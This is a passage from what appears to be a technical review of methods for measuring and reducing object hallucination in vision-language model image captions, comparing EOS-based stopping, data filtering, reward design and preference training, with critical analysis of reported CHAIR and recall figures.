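Many researchers try to control for length by giving every method the same maximum number of tokens, often 64. A 64-token limit is well below the natural length of a detailed caption, so it cuts off much of the text where hallucinated objects cluster. In *ONLY* (2025), the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIRs of 26.2 percent with a limit of 64 tokens and 55.0 percent with a limit of 128.

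The choice of token limit can change which method looks better. M3ID, described earlier, strengthens the image's influence as the caption grows. Its CHAIRs was lower than that of unmodified LLaVA-1.5 at 64 tokens (21.4 against 26.2 percent) but slightly higher at 128 tokens (56.6 against 55.0 percent). A comparison only at 64 tokens would have missed the later part of the caption, which M3ID is mainly supposed to improve.

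Captions generated under the same length limit can still differ in length. In the main comparison by Sandhu and colleagues, their attention-head method shortened captions from 61.1 to 29.6 words and lowered recall. The captions became shorter partly because the preferred answers in the training data were human-written COCO captions, which are much shorter than the model's own.

| Token limit | CHAIRs, original model | CHAIRs, with the method | Words, original model | Words, with the method |
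|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 28.0% | 21.5% | 49.5 | 27.9 |
| 80 | 36.5% | 23.0% | 60.8 | 29.6 |
| 128 | 51.3% | 21.5% | 84.2 | 43.7 |

The relative reduction grows from 23 percent at the lowest limit to 58 percent at the highest. Sandhu and colleagues conclude that the original model drifts away from the image as it generates more tokens, while the modified one does not. But the original model's captions are nearly twice as long at every limit, so the comparison can't show how much of the reduction comes from writing less. Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully match length. They do rule out the possibility that any extra training of this kind has the same effect, since training the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers left CHAIRs at the original level.

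Wu and colleagues use a better version of the test. They let both models finish their captions, cut them to the first 64 tokens, and report F1 as well as CHAIR. Their method, CAS, lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs by 12.6 points in the cut captions and 21.8 points in the full ones. For Qwen-VL, the reductions were 2.0 and 12.8 points, which suggests that most of the benefit comes in the later text, which a 64-token comparison leaves out. F1 stayed the same or rose in all four models.

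### What a fair comparison should hold constant

Comparisons of object hallucination should hold recall constant rather than length. LeHaCE, the equal-length method from an earlier section, is useful for comparing models whose captions naturally differ in length. But it would not detect when a model like RLAIF-V names fewer objects in just as many words. Matching recall controls for errors that a model avoids by leaving things out.

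Some researchers already require recall to stay close to the original model's. Jana and colleagues point out that shortening captions alone can lower CHAIRs, and report that their method keeps recall within two points of the original. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) compares only settings that keep at least 95 percent of the original recall.

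For LLaVA-1.5 in Lee's tests, the 95 percent rule would allow recall to fall from 80.5 to 76.5 percent. Stopping the original model early to reach almost exactly that level lowers CHAIRi from 14.4 to 10.6 percent and CHAIRs from 47.2 to 34.6 percent, relative reductions of about 26 and 27 percent. *Adaptive Residual-Update Steering for Low-Overhead Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision Language Models* reports average reductions of 28.6 and 33.2 percent for its method across three models. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ and the method may well have kept more recall than the rule requires. Still, a small loss of recall can account for a large drop in hallucination, so it is safer to compare a method with the original model's stopping curve at exactly the same recall.

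Comparing captions at equal recall does not correct for repetition. Wu and colleagues show an example in which a method that raises attention to the image made LLaVA-1.5 write the same sentence about a pair of scissors on a table over and over. Each repetition lowers CHAIRi without changing recall, so a fair comparison should also count each object only once.

Recall also covers only the objects on a benchmark's list. A caption that gives the colour, position and condition of every object can have the same recall as one that only names them. The more detailed caption has many more chances to be wrong, and neither its length nor its object recall measures what the reader gains from the detail. A fair comparison of dense captions would also have to match how many of the picture's attributes and relations each one covers. The claim-by-claim audits account for this coverage when they count missing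 claims.

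## Teaching a model when to stop

An EOS bias makes a model more likely to stop by adding the same amount to the end-of-sequence token's score for every picture. A better rule would depend on the picture, because a model might run out of things it can recognise after one sentence about a blank wall but only after ten about a street market. *Less is More* (Yue, Zhang and Jin, 2024) began a line of work that tries to teach models to stop at that point.

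"Less is More: Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination from an EOS Decision Perspective" argues that models write too much because their training captions are too detailed. Caption makers typically collect details from several human annotators or specialised vision models, then have a language model rewrite them as long paragraphs. The captions can include things too small or unclear for the VLM to recognise. Because the VLM is trained to produce these details anyway, it learns to keep writing after it has covered everything it can see. Consistent with this, the probability that LLaVA-7B assigned to the end-of-sequence (EOS) token at the true ends of its training captions fell over the second half of training.

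### What makes a model more likely to stop

Yue and colleagues first looked at which parts of the input affect LLaVA-1.5-7B's choice of EOS, using 500 detailed descriptions sampled from its training data. For each earlier token, they multiplied its attention weight by how strongly a change in that weight would affect the prediction. When the model predicted an ordinary word near the end of a description, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the previous sentences together. When it predicted EOS, the previous sentences mattered far more.

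They take this as a sign that the model checks whether the whole description is complete. But the ordinary words came from the middle of a sentence, while EOS comes after a full stop. The first word of a new sentence may also depend mostly on the previous sentences, so comparing EOS with first words would have been a better test.

Their second experiment is more informative. They kept the descriptions the same, changed what the model could see, and measured the probability of EOS after each sentence:

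- Adding noise to the picture raised the probability of EOS.
- Adding a second, unrelated picture lowered it.
- Replacing the picture with an unrelated one also lowered it.
- Hiding the first 30 tokens of the description lowered it.

All four results make sense if the model is more likely to stop when the text covers more of what it can recognise. Noise leaves less to describe, while a new picture or hidden text leaves more. Replacing the picture is probably the best test, because the length of the text and the amount of visual material stay about the same. Hiding 30 tokens could also lower the probability of EOS by making the description seem shorter.

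The results also show that the image still affects when the model stops, even if it has little effect on many of the words. They fit the exhausted-content account from the experiments on moving hallucinations, and suggest that a model might continue after running out of clear content because training has penalised it for stopping.

However, Yue and colleagues measured these probabilities on training captions, so they did not test whether a high EOS probability marks the point where hallucinations begin in captions the model writes itself. Lee's stopping curve is some evidence that it does, since most of the objects that a small EOS bias removed were hallucinated.

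### Removing the penalty for stopping

Ordinary training raises the probability of the next token in the training caption and lowers the probability of every other token. Until the caption ends, the end-of-sequence (EOS) token is one of those other tokens. So if the model gives EOS a high probability after a sentence but the caption continues, training makes the model less likely to stop there.

Yue and colleagues' method, selective EOS supervision, removes this penalty. When the next token is an ordinary word, they leave EOS out of the softmax:

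p(word) = exp(score of the word) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens except EOS

When the caption really ends, they use the ordinary softmax, so the model still learns to choose EOS there.

Suppose a training caption reads "A man throws a frisbee to a dog. A tag hangs from its collar", and the model cannot make out the tag. After the first sentence, the exponentials of the model's scores are 2 for "A", 3 for "The" and 5 for EOS, and there are no other tokens. In this kind of training, each score changes in proportion to the token's target (1 for the correct token, 0 for the others) minus its probability. The table uses a step size of 1.

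| Token | Ordinary probability | Change in score | Probability without EOS | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 20% | +0.8 | 40% | +0.6 |
| The | 30% | −0.3 | 60% | −0.6 |
| EOS | 50% | −0.5 | Left out | 0 |

After one ordinary step, the probability of EOS falls from 50 to 31 percent. With the modified softmax it falls only to 49 percent, because the score of "A" has risen while the score of EOS has stayed the same. (In a real model, training changes weights that many predictions share, so the scores do not move this independently.)

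An important weakness of the method, in principle, is that its objective rewards a general tendency to stop sooner as well as stopping in the right place. Adding a constant to the EOS score everywhere would lower the training loss at the true ends of captions and leave it unchanged elsewhere. In practice, the average probability of EOS rose during the extra training and then levelled off, while ordinary training on the same data left it unchanged. We can conclude that the model has learned more than an EOS bias only if its captions are better than those of the original model stopped early.

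### Fewer errors, and sometimes much lower recall

Yue and colleagues gave four existing models one more round of training with this objective, using either about 23,000 detailed descriptions or the full set of about 150,000 instruction examples that contains them. Training LLaVA-1.5-7B on the smaller set took only about 0.6 GPU-hours. They tested the models on 500 COCO pictures.

| Model | Extra training | Length in words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall |
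|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 100.6 | 50.0% | 15.4% | 77.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Descriptions | 79.7 | 40.2% | 12.3% | 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Full set | 76.2 | 36.8% | 11.3% | 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 100.9 | 47.2% | 13.0% | 77.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Descriptions | 85.1 | 36.8% | 11.4% | 75.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | None | 87.2 | 38.0% | 11.1% | 66.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | Descriptions | 62.2 | 27.0% | 9.8% | 66.6% |
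| LLaVA-7B | None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| LLaVA-7B | Descriptions | 39.9 | 27.0% | 13.2% | 57.1% |

Ordinary training on the same data did not reduce hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the improvement comes from the changed objective, not the additional training.

The results are good for the two LLaVA-1.5 models and for MiniGPT-v2, which lost no recall, but poor for the original LLaVA, whose captions were already short. LLaVA's recall fell by 7.7 points while its CHAIRi fell by only 0.6, so the shorter captions were hardly more accurate per mention. Training LLaVA with the new objective from the start had a similar effect. Recall was 55.9 percent, about 9 points lower than with ordinary training, CHAIRs was 24.2 percent, and CHAIRi was 11.6 percent. An equal mix of the ordinary and new objectives gave 57.5 percent recall, 26.6 percent CHAIRs, and 11.0 percent CHAIRi.

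Yue and colleagues also counted the objects that disappeared from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions after the model was trained on the full set. Of these 367 objects, 263 (72 percent) were hallucinated. The average number of correct objects per caption fell from 2.45 to 2.36, and the average number of hallucinated objects fell from 0.90 to 0.55. These figures imply that F1, counted by distinct object, rose from 75.1 to 77.6 percent.

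The counts also imply that retraining did more than shorten the captions. If both counts cover the same 500 pictures, the retrained model named about 150 objects that the original captions did not, and about 60 percent of these were hallucinated. The model still makes new mistakes when it words a caption differently, but it makes fewer mistakes overall.

The training did not help with yes/no questions. On the POPE benchmark, accuracy was 86.9 percent before and 86.8 percent after. One would expect this if the model had learned when to stop but had not become better at recognising objects.

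### Comparison with simpler ways to shorten captions

Yue and colleagues compared their method with two simple alternatives. Truncation keeps a fixed percentage of the words in every caption, however much the picture contains. The length penalty adjusts the score of EOS by an amount that changes exponentially with length, so the model's own EOS score still affects when the caption ends. They varied the percentage and the size of the penalty to measure how hallucination changed with recall. Both alternatives reduced hallucination, but either by less than the new training did or with a greater loss of recall.

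They did not test a constant EOS bias, but Lee's results allow a rough comparison. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, selective EOS supervision reduced CHAIRs and CHAIRi by about 26 and 27 percent in relative terms and lowered recall by 2.8 points. In Lee's tests, a constant EOS bias gave almost the same relative reductions but lowered recall by 4.0 points. The two tests used different samples of pictures, so the difference of about one point in recall loss is uncertain. If it is real, the model has learned something about when to stop, but a constant bias would still achieve most of the reduction in hallucination without any training.

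Results on AMBER also show fewer errors and slightly lower coverage. *Octopus* (2025) quotes a CHAIR of 5.1 percent and a coverage of 49.1 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the method, but marks them as not directly comparable with its own tests. Lee measured 7.5 and 51.8 percent for the original model. Yue and colleagues tested only models from 2023, so their results do not show how much current models would gain.

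### Filtering the training captions

If some captions teach a model not to stop, removing them should have a similar effect to changing the objective. Yue and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B to score each training example in two ways:

S_neg = sum of −ln(1 − p(EOS)) over all positions where the text continues

S_pos = −ln p(EOS) at the position where the text ends

The harmfulness of a training example is S_neg − S_pos. S_neg is high when the caption continues where the model would probably have stopped, so training on it would discourage the model from stopping. S_pos is high when the caption ends where the model would probably have continued, so training on it would encourage the model to stop.

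The table shows two made-up captions of two sentences each, ignoring positions in the middle of sentences.

| Caption | EOS probability after the first sentence | EOS probability at the end | S_neg | S_pos | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes on after the model would stop | 60% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Ends before the model would stop | 20% | 30% | 0.22 | 1.20 | −0.98 |

Yue and colleagues then trained LLaVA-7B from scratch on different subsets of the data, using the ordinary objective. The F1 column is calculated per mention from their figures.

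| Examples removed | Length in words | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| Most harmful 10% | 63.7 | 35.4% | 14.0% | 64.5% | 73.7% |
| Most harmful 20% | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% | 71.0% |
| Most harmful 30% | 49.2 | 29.4% | 11.7% | 58.0% | 70.0% |
| Random 20% | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% | 72.7% |
| Least harmful 20% | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% | 74.3% |

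Removing the least harmful 20 percent of the training examples nearly doubled the length of the model's captions and raised CHAIRs by 11 points, although the average length of the training texts hardly changed (176.8 words instead of 178.3). The model's caption length therefore depends on both the average length of the training captions and where they end relative to what the model would have written.

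The smaller differences are less reliable because each row comes from a single training run. Removing a random 20 percent made captions 11 words longer and lowered CHAIRi by 2 points, while removing the most harmful 10 percent had almost no effect on hallucination.

Whether the filter improves captions depends on how much recall matters. Removing the most harmful 20 percent lowered CHAIRs by 8.4 points, but it also lowered recall by 5.9 points and F1 by 3. The opposite selection produced long captions with the most errors but also the highest recall, and their F1 was about the same as without filtering. Counting by mention may make these longer captions look better than they are if they repeat more correct objects.

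The filter also does not directly test the original diagnosis. It selects examples by the probability of EOS, and Yue and colleagues did not check whether the removed examples described more details the model could not see. Those examples might only be longer than the model's usual captions for similar pictures.

### Training on concise data

Leavitt, Joshi and colleagues at DatologyAI, a data curation company, also changed the training data, mainly to make models cheaper to run. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) compares pairs of models that differ only in their training data. One model in each pair learned from a public dataset, and the other from a version of it the company had curated for concise and correct answers.

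The captions of the pair with about 2 billion parameters had these averages:

| Measure | Public data | Curated data |
|---|---|---|
| Length in characters | 2,449 | 993 |
| Unsupported claims per caption | 2.45 | 1.98 |
| Share of checkable claims that are supported | 81.5% | 83.3% |
| Recall on a separate benchmark | 62.4% | 63.0% |

The curated captions were 59 percent shorter and had 19 percent fewer unsupported claims, with no loss of recall. Most methods that shorten captions do worse. Leavitt and colleagues attribute the drop in unsupported claims to brevity, and say that the curated model is about as accurate per character as the other model.

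Their figures do not fit that last statement. The curated model makes about 2.0 unsupported claims per 1,000 characters, compared with 1.0 for the other model, probably because it writes fewer filler words around each claim. If the shares in the table are pooled over all captions, the curated model's captions contain about 11.9 checkable claims each and the other model's about 13.2. The curated model therefore makes only about 10 percent fewer claims in 59 percent less text. Roughly half of the drop in unsupported claims comes from making fewer claims, and the other half from a lower error rate per claim.

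The choice of measure also affects comparisons between models. Leavitt and colleagues compared 14 models using a program that matched each caption's words against three reference captions. Models with longer captions appeared to hallucinate much more, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between length and hallucination rate. This correlation disappeared when a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split the captions into claims and judged each one. The word-matching program had counted words such as "appears" and "depicts" as unsupported content.

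The language model was not given the pictures, so it could label a correct detail as unsupported if no reference caption mentioned it. This would tend to penalise more detailed captions. The curation also changed both the length and the correctness of the training data, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect comes from concise examples alone.

Longer captions still had better coverage in a comparison with a recent model from another company. Qwen3.5-2B, which writes long, step-by-step answers, mentioned 80.3 percent of the recall benchmark's targets, compared with 67.2 percent for the curated model of similar size. But only 79.9 percent of its captions had at least 70 percent of their claims supported, compared with 90.1 percent for the curated model. The gaps were smaller but in the same directions for models of about 4 billion parameters.

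### Stopping when the image has little influence

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and measures during generation how much the image matters. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection*, use gradients, which show how much the scores for the next token would change after a small change to each input token. Their method, GACD, adds up the sizes of these gradients separately for the image, the prompt and the text written so far:

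image influence = image total / (image total + prompt total + written text total)

GACD ends the caption if this ratio is below a threshold for the first token after a sentence. (The paper's formula refers to the token after EOS, which presumably means the end of a sentence, since the caption would otherwise already be over.) For example, if the totals are 6 for the image, 40 for the prompt and 54 for the written text, the ratio is 6 percent. With the threshold of 7 percent that Wang and colleagues chose for LLaVA-1.5, the caption would end there.

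GACD has two other parts, which strengthen the image's influence on each word and reduce the tendency to name objects that often occur together. Wang and colleagues tested these parts with and without the stopping rule on COCO pictures.

| Model | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46.2% → 41.0% | 11.3% → 10.9% | 79.4% → 77.3% | 95.5 → 85.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 53.2% → 47.4% | 14.0% → 13.4% | 74.6% → 72.3% | 105.7 → 93.9 |
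| mPLUG-Owl2 | 52.3% → 45.0% | 14.2% → 12.4% | 78.0% → 74.9% | 95.5 → 83.5 |

The stopping rule lowered CHAIRs by 5 to 7 points and recall by 2 to 3. It had little effect on CHAIRi in two of the three models, which suggests that the text it removed was not much less accurate per mention than the rest. The other two parts of GACD lowered CHAIRi by 2.1 to 3.4 points without reducing recall in any model.

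These figures conflict with a separate count in the same paper, in which the rule ended only 8.7 percent of LLaVA-1.5's captions early and reduced the average length by 0.7 tokens. To lower the average from 95.5 to 85.0 tokens, as in the table, the rule would have had to remove about 120 tokens from each of those captions, more than the average caption contains.

Wang and colleagues also varied the threshold, keeping the other parts of GACD switched on.

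| Model | Threshold | CHAIRs | CHAIRi | Recall | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Without GACD | 48.8% | 13.4% | 78.6% | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 77.3% | 85.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 8% | 36.6% | 10.2% | 75.2% | 75.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 9% | 31.4% | 10.2% | 70.8% | 63.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 12% | 23.5% | 6.5% | 55.0% | 54.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 5% | 29.0% | 8.5% | 68.5% | 119.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 11% | 17.8% | 7.5% | 53.0% | 62.7 |
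| InternVL2 | 8% | 37.0% | 8.6% | 65.8% | 180.4 |
| InternVL2 | 14% | 32.9% | 7.9% | 64.0% | 162.2 |

High thresholds sharply reduce recall. In LLaVA-1.6, raising the threshold from 5 to 11 percent lowered recall by 15.5 points but CHAIRi by only 1 point. For LLaVA-1.5, the 12 percent setting was meant to match the low CHAIR scores of two attention-based methods, whose developers had not reported recall alongside them. GACD's scores were slightly lower than both, but its recall was 23.6 points below the original model's.

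A plain EOS bias seems to keep much more recall than GACD at a similar level of hallucination. When Lee used one to stop LLaVA-1.5 earlier, recall fell to 68.4 percent and CHAIRs was 22.4 percent. GACD's CHAIRs was slightly higher, and its recall was only 55.0 percent. The two were tested on different pictures, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap in recall.

One possible reason is that the growing text dilutes the image influence, just as it dilutes total attention to the image. If so, the rule may act partly as a length limit. The rule also uses only the first token of the next sentence, which is often a word such as "The" or "In" that the model can predict without the image. Wang and colleagues found that punctuation and word endings have low image influence for this reason, even when nothing is wrong.

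The rule also needs a separate threshold for each model, from 2.5 percent for mPLUG-Owl2 to 25 percent for InstructBLIP. The scores at the chosen thresholds match those in the main results exactly, so the researchers seem to have used the test pictures to choose the thresholds. A fixed EOS bias also needs tuning, but it adds almost no computation, whereas GACD roughly doubled the running time in a test on yes/no questions.

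### Training a model to continue

Some models have the opposite problem and stop too soon. Models trained on ordinary COCO captions usually write about ten words. In *The Devil is in the EOS*, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva (2025) trained three such models to write more by lowering the probability of EOS.

Their method needs no detailed captions or quality scores. The model writes a caption, and training then slightly lowers the probability of the EOS token that ended it. Repeating this makes the captions longer. The researchers trained only the layers that connect the vision encoder to the language model, used a very low learning rate, and stopped training when captions reached 60 tokens.

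| Model | Length in words | Recall | CHAIRi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 with OPT | 11.6 → 34.3 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 with FlanT5 | 10.1 → 43.6 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10.3 → 23.4 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

Hallucination and F1 both rose in all three models. Counted by mention, F1 rose from 65 to 74 percent for BLIP-2 with OPT, from 60 to 73 percent with FlanT5, and from 70 to 72 percent for PaliGemma. If the captions rarely repeat objects, more than 80 percent of the additional objects were correct. Only about 38 percent of the objects that early stopping removed from LLaVA-1.5's captions in Lee's tests were correct. Different models and pictures explain some of this gap, but it also fits the idea that the first additional details are usually easy to recognise and later ones are not.

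The increase in hallucination looks larger when measured with ALOHa, which is not limited to COCO's 80 categories. ALOHa uses a language model to extract objects from a caption and compares them with objects from reference captions and an object detector. A higher score means fewer hallucinations. On pictures with detailed reference captions, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.389 for BLIP-2 with FlanT5 and from 0.616 to 0.482 for PaliGemma. TinyLLaVA, a small model trained to write detailed captions, scored 0.429, between the two retrained models.

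Blocking EOS while the model writes works much less well than training. Both methods made captions longer, but blocking EOS also made them repetitive, and some ended in fragments of web code. GPT-4 rated the captions' coherence from 1 to 5. On one set of detailed captions, PaliGemma's score fell from 3.59 to 3.25 after training and to 1.89 with EOS blocked.

The retrained models also changed earlier parts of their captions rather than only adding text at the end. PaliGemma first described one picture as two young children hugging in front of a Christmas tree. After retraining, it included a house with lights in the same sentence. Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva explain that lowering the probability of EOS at the end of a whole caption also makes the model less likely to start captions that would end early. Changing how a model learns to stop can therefore change what it writes from the beginning,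 as it also did in Yue and colleagues' retrained models.

The benefit has a limit, because longer training led to more repetition and more hallucination. When detailed captions are available, Mohamed and Kementchedjhieva recommend using their method only briefly, then training on those captions.

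## Reducing errors while keeping captions long

Stopping a caption early removes mentions of real objects along with false ones. Other methods keep captions long and are designed to make the later text more accurate, either by training the model or by choosing among several possible continuations during generation. Only some of them have been shown to improve accuracy at equal recall.

### PAGER's four rewards

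Hu and colleagues built a training method, PAGER (Position-Aware Grounded Evidence Reinforcement), on their audit's finding that captions have more contradictions in the middle and vaguer endings. Training starts from Qwen3-VL-4B. The model writes eight captions for each picture, and a language model scores them against claims from a reference description. Training then makes captions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

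The score has four terms:

- Coverage: each claim that the caption supports adds its weight, and each claim that it contradicts subtracts half its weight. Missing claims count as zero. The result is divided by the total weight of all claims.
- Detail in the middle: supported claims about visual details, relations and actions earn another 30 percent of their weight if they appear in the second or third quarter.
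- Vague endings: the score falls by 0.2 times the share of generic sentences in the last quarter.
- Length: each caption has a budget of 512 characters plus 100 for every claim. A caption that is x characters over budget loses 0.05 × ln(1 + x).

For example, the reference for the eight-sentence frisbee caption from the section on audits has seven claims with a total weight of 12.5, again leaving out claims that only name an object.

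| Term | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | (5 − 0.5 × 5.5) / 12.5 | 0.18 |
| Detail in the middle | 0.3 × 3.5 / 12.5 | 0.084 |
| Vague ending | −0.2 × 1/2 | −0.1 |
| Length | Under the budget of 1,212 characters | 0 |
| Total | | 0.164 |

Rewarding coverage alone would encourage longer captions. Leaving out a claim scores zero, while a guess gains the claim's full weight if it is right and loses half that weight if it contradicts the reference. Such a guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above one third. When Hu and colleagues trained with coverage alone, the model repeated or reworded high-weight details. A fixed length limit then made descriptions of busy pictures too short, so they set the limit according to the number of claims.

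The length penalty rises steeply at first and then nearly levels off. It is 0.23 for a caption 100 characters over budget and only 0.35 for one 1,000 characters over. The penalty therefore does more to keep captions within budget than to limit how far they exceed it.

The scoring can also reward invented details. If the model replaces "The scene feels relaxed" with "A fence runs along the lawn", its score rises by 0.1 whether or not there is a fence, because the reference doesn't mention one. Hu and colleagues rely on the coverage term to penalize invented details, but it can penalize only those that contradict a claim.

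### Smaller middle peak, less generic endings

The table compares PAGER with the original model and two others of the same size. One had ordinary training on PixMo-Cap, a set of detailed captions. The other, CapRL, learned from how well questions about a picture could be answered from its caption alone. The middle peak is the contradicted share in the two middle quarters minus the share in the first quarter. Every sentence counts equally here, so the figures differ from the weighted ones in the original audit.

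| Model | Length in tokens | Middle peak | Last quarter: supported | Contradicted | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 257 | 9.6 points | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary training | 131 | 9.1 points | 29.6% | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| CapRL | 475 | 12.5 points | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 412 | 3.6 points | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |

(The lengths are for the ImageInWords pictures, and the other columns are for the 198 pictures used in the audit.)

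PAGER shrank the middle peak by more than half and made endings less generic, though about a third of the sentences in the last quarter are still generic. The published differences between quarters imply that the opening hardly changed. About 53 percent of its sentences were supported and 32 percent contradicted, both before and after training.

Leaving out generic sentences makes the change clearer. In the original model, the share of checkable sentences that are contradicted rises from 38 percent in the first quarter to 51 percent in the last. With PAGER, it falls from 38 to 35 percent. This is good evidence that long captions do not have to become less accurate towards the end.

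The separate rewards for the middle and the end seem to matter. Without the reward for detail in the middle, the peak was 10.3 points. When Hu and colleagues replaced both rewards with one that grew with position, generic sentences in the last quarter fell to 30.7 percent. But contradicted sentences rose to 29.1 percent, so some of the added detail was wrong.

A different language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which had no part in the training, also judged the captions. By its judgments, the middle peak fell from 8.9 points before training to 4.1 after. Shorter training runs on versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters also lowered the peak to about 4 points.

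Two volunteers checked about 100 generic sentences from PAGER's last quarters against the pictures, looking for errors hidden by the generic label. They judged 5 percent to be wrong, compared with 4 percent for the original model. The loophole therefore doesn't seem to have caused many new errors, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest increase.

### Longer captions, but how many more facts?

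PAGER's captions are about 60 percent longer than the original model's on ImageInWords and 85 percent longer on DOCCI. A smaller share of their sentences is contradicted, but if sentences are about as long as before, each caption still contains roughly 40 to 60 percent more contradicted sentences.

It is less clear how much correct information the extra text adds. On ImageInWords, Hu and colleagues report 5.46 facts per 100 tokens for the original model and 3.43 for PAGER. Multiplying these rates by the average caption lengths gives about 14 facts per caption for both. On DOCCI, the same calculation gives about 12 for the original model and 14 for PAGER. The supported share of the last quarter suggests a larger gain than these counts do.

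Some of the extra length comes from repetition and comments about the caption itself. For example, PAGER's caption of the arcade machine mentioned in the section on audits ends with a summary of textures and colours, most of which it has already described, followed by a statement that the caption contains "no speculative details" about what the machine does.

Overall quality scores rose only slightly. DCScore-F1, which combines the accuracy and coverage of small units of information, went from 0.507 to 0.526 on ImageInWords. CapRL scored higher, at 0.552. PAGER improved accuracy late in the caption, but Hu and colleagues did not compare the models at equal recall, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would remain under that comparison.

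Preference votes favour PAGER much more strongly, but judges may like longer captions even when they contain more errors. In pairwise comparisons on ImageInWords, with ties left out, the 131-token model beat PAGER 1 percent of the time, the 257-token original 4 percent, and the 475-token CapRL 8 percent. The order was the same on DOCCI. These results are consistent with judges preferring longer captions, but the longer captions also had higher DCScore-F1, so the votes can't separate the effect of length from that of content. Length alone did not decide the votes, because PAGER beat the longer CapRL 89 percent to 8 percent. PAGER also won 78 percent of first-place votes from five volunteers, against 18 percent for CapRL and 4 percent for the model with ordinary training. Measuring a bias towards length would require captions that contain the same facts and errors in different numbers of words.

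### Rewarding coverage in video captions

EVA-Cap, a model that describes videos with sound, shows what can happen when rewards do not directly penalise invention. Shi, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *EVA-Cap*, first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on 63,000 videos with captions averaging 504 words. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the share of reference events that the caption covers:

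coverage reward = reference events covered / all reference events

Two other rewards measure whether the caption links events to the right people and matches sounds to on-screen events. None of the three rewards penalizes a caption for describing an event that did not happen.

| Model | Missed events | Hallucinated events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41.7% | 15.4% | 57.1% |
| EVA-Cap | 17.6% | 17.0% | 34.6% |
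| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 18.1% | 13.3% | 31.3% |

EVA-Cap misses far fewer events than the model it started from but hallucinates slightly more, so the improvement in the total comes entirely from coverage. Because this comparison includes the effects of the first stage of training, it does not show how much of either change comes from the rewards.

The increase in hallucination is small compared with the gain in coverage, and may only reflect the larger number of events described. Gemini-2.5-Pro misses about as many events as EVA-Cap but hallucinates fewer, so high coverage is possible at a lower hallucination rate than EVA-Cap's.

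### Training on the first wrong sentence

SENTINEL, a training method by Peng and colleagues, is meant to prevent the first hallucination in a caption rather than improve particular parts of it. This approach follows from their experiment in which a second sentence without hallucinations led to fewer errors later in the caption.

To create the training data, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence of a description. Two object detectors check the objects in each candidate. An object counts as real if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. Peng and colleagues ignore objects that only one detector finds.

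A clean candidate and a hallucinated one form a training pair. The clean one then becomes part of the description, and the process repeats for the next sentence. The text before each pair is therefore always clean, so the rejected sentence is the first to contain a hallucination.

For example, after "A man throws a frisbee to a dog", the pair might be "The dog jumps for the frisbee" and "A backpack lies next to the dog". Preference optimization then compares how much training has changed the probability of each sentence:

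change = ln(probability in the trained model / probability in the original model)

loss = −ln σ(0.1 × (change for the clean sentence − change for the hallucinated sentence))

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the clean sentence gains probability relative to the hallucinated one. Both probabilities depend on the picture, the prompt and the earlier text.

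Peng and colleagues used about 8,600 pairs to train LLaVA-1.5-7B and compared several versions on Object HalBench, which counts hallucinated objects in detailed descriptions.

| Training | Descriptions with an error | Object mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 27.9% |
| Pairs of whole captions | 10.1% | 5.5% |
| Pairs only where the first hallucination occurs | 5.3% | 3.2% |
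| Pairs of sentences after clean text (SENTINEL) | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| Pairs of sentences after the model's ordinary text | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| Pairs of sentences after hallucinated text | 14.3% | 7.1% |

Training on single sentences worked better than training on whole captions, and it worked best when the text before the sentence was clean, meaning free of hallucinations. Peng and colleagues take the second result as further evidence that the first hallucination is the right place to intervene. Clean context may also help because a model trained this way mostly writes clean text, so training pairs that follow clean text are closer to the contexts in which it will generate its next sentence.

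SENTINEL also works on newer models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where it cut the share of descriptions with an error from 15.0 to 4.7 percent. On AMBER, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR score from 8.4 to 2.9 percent.

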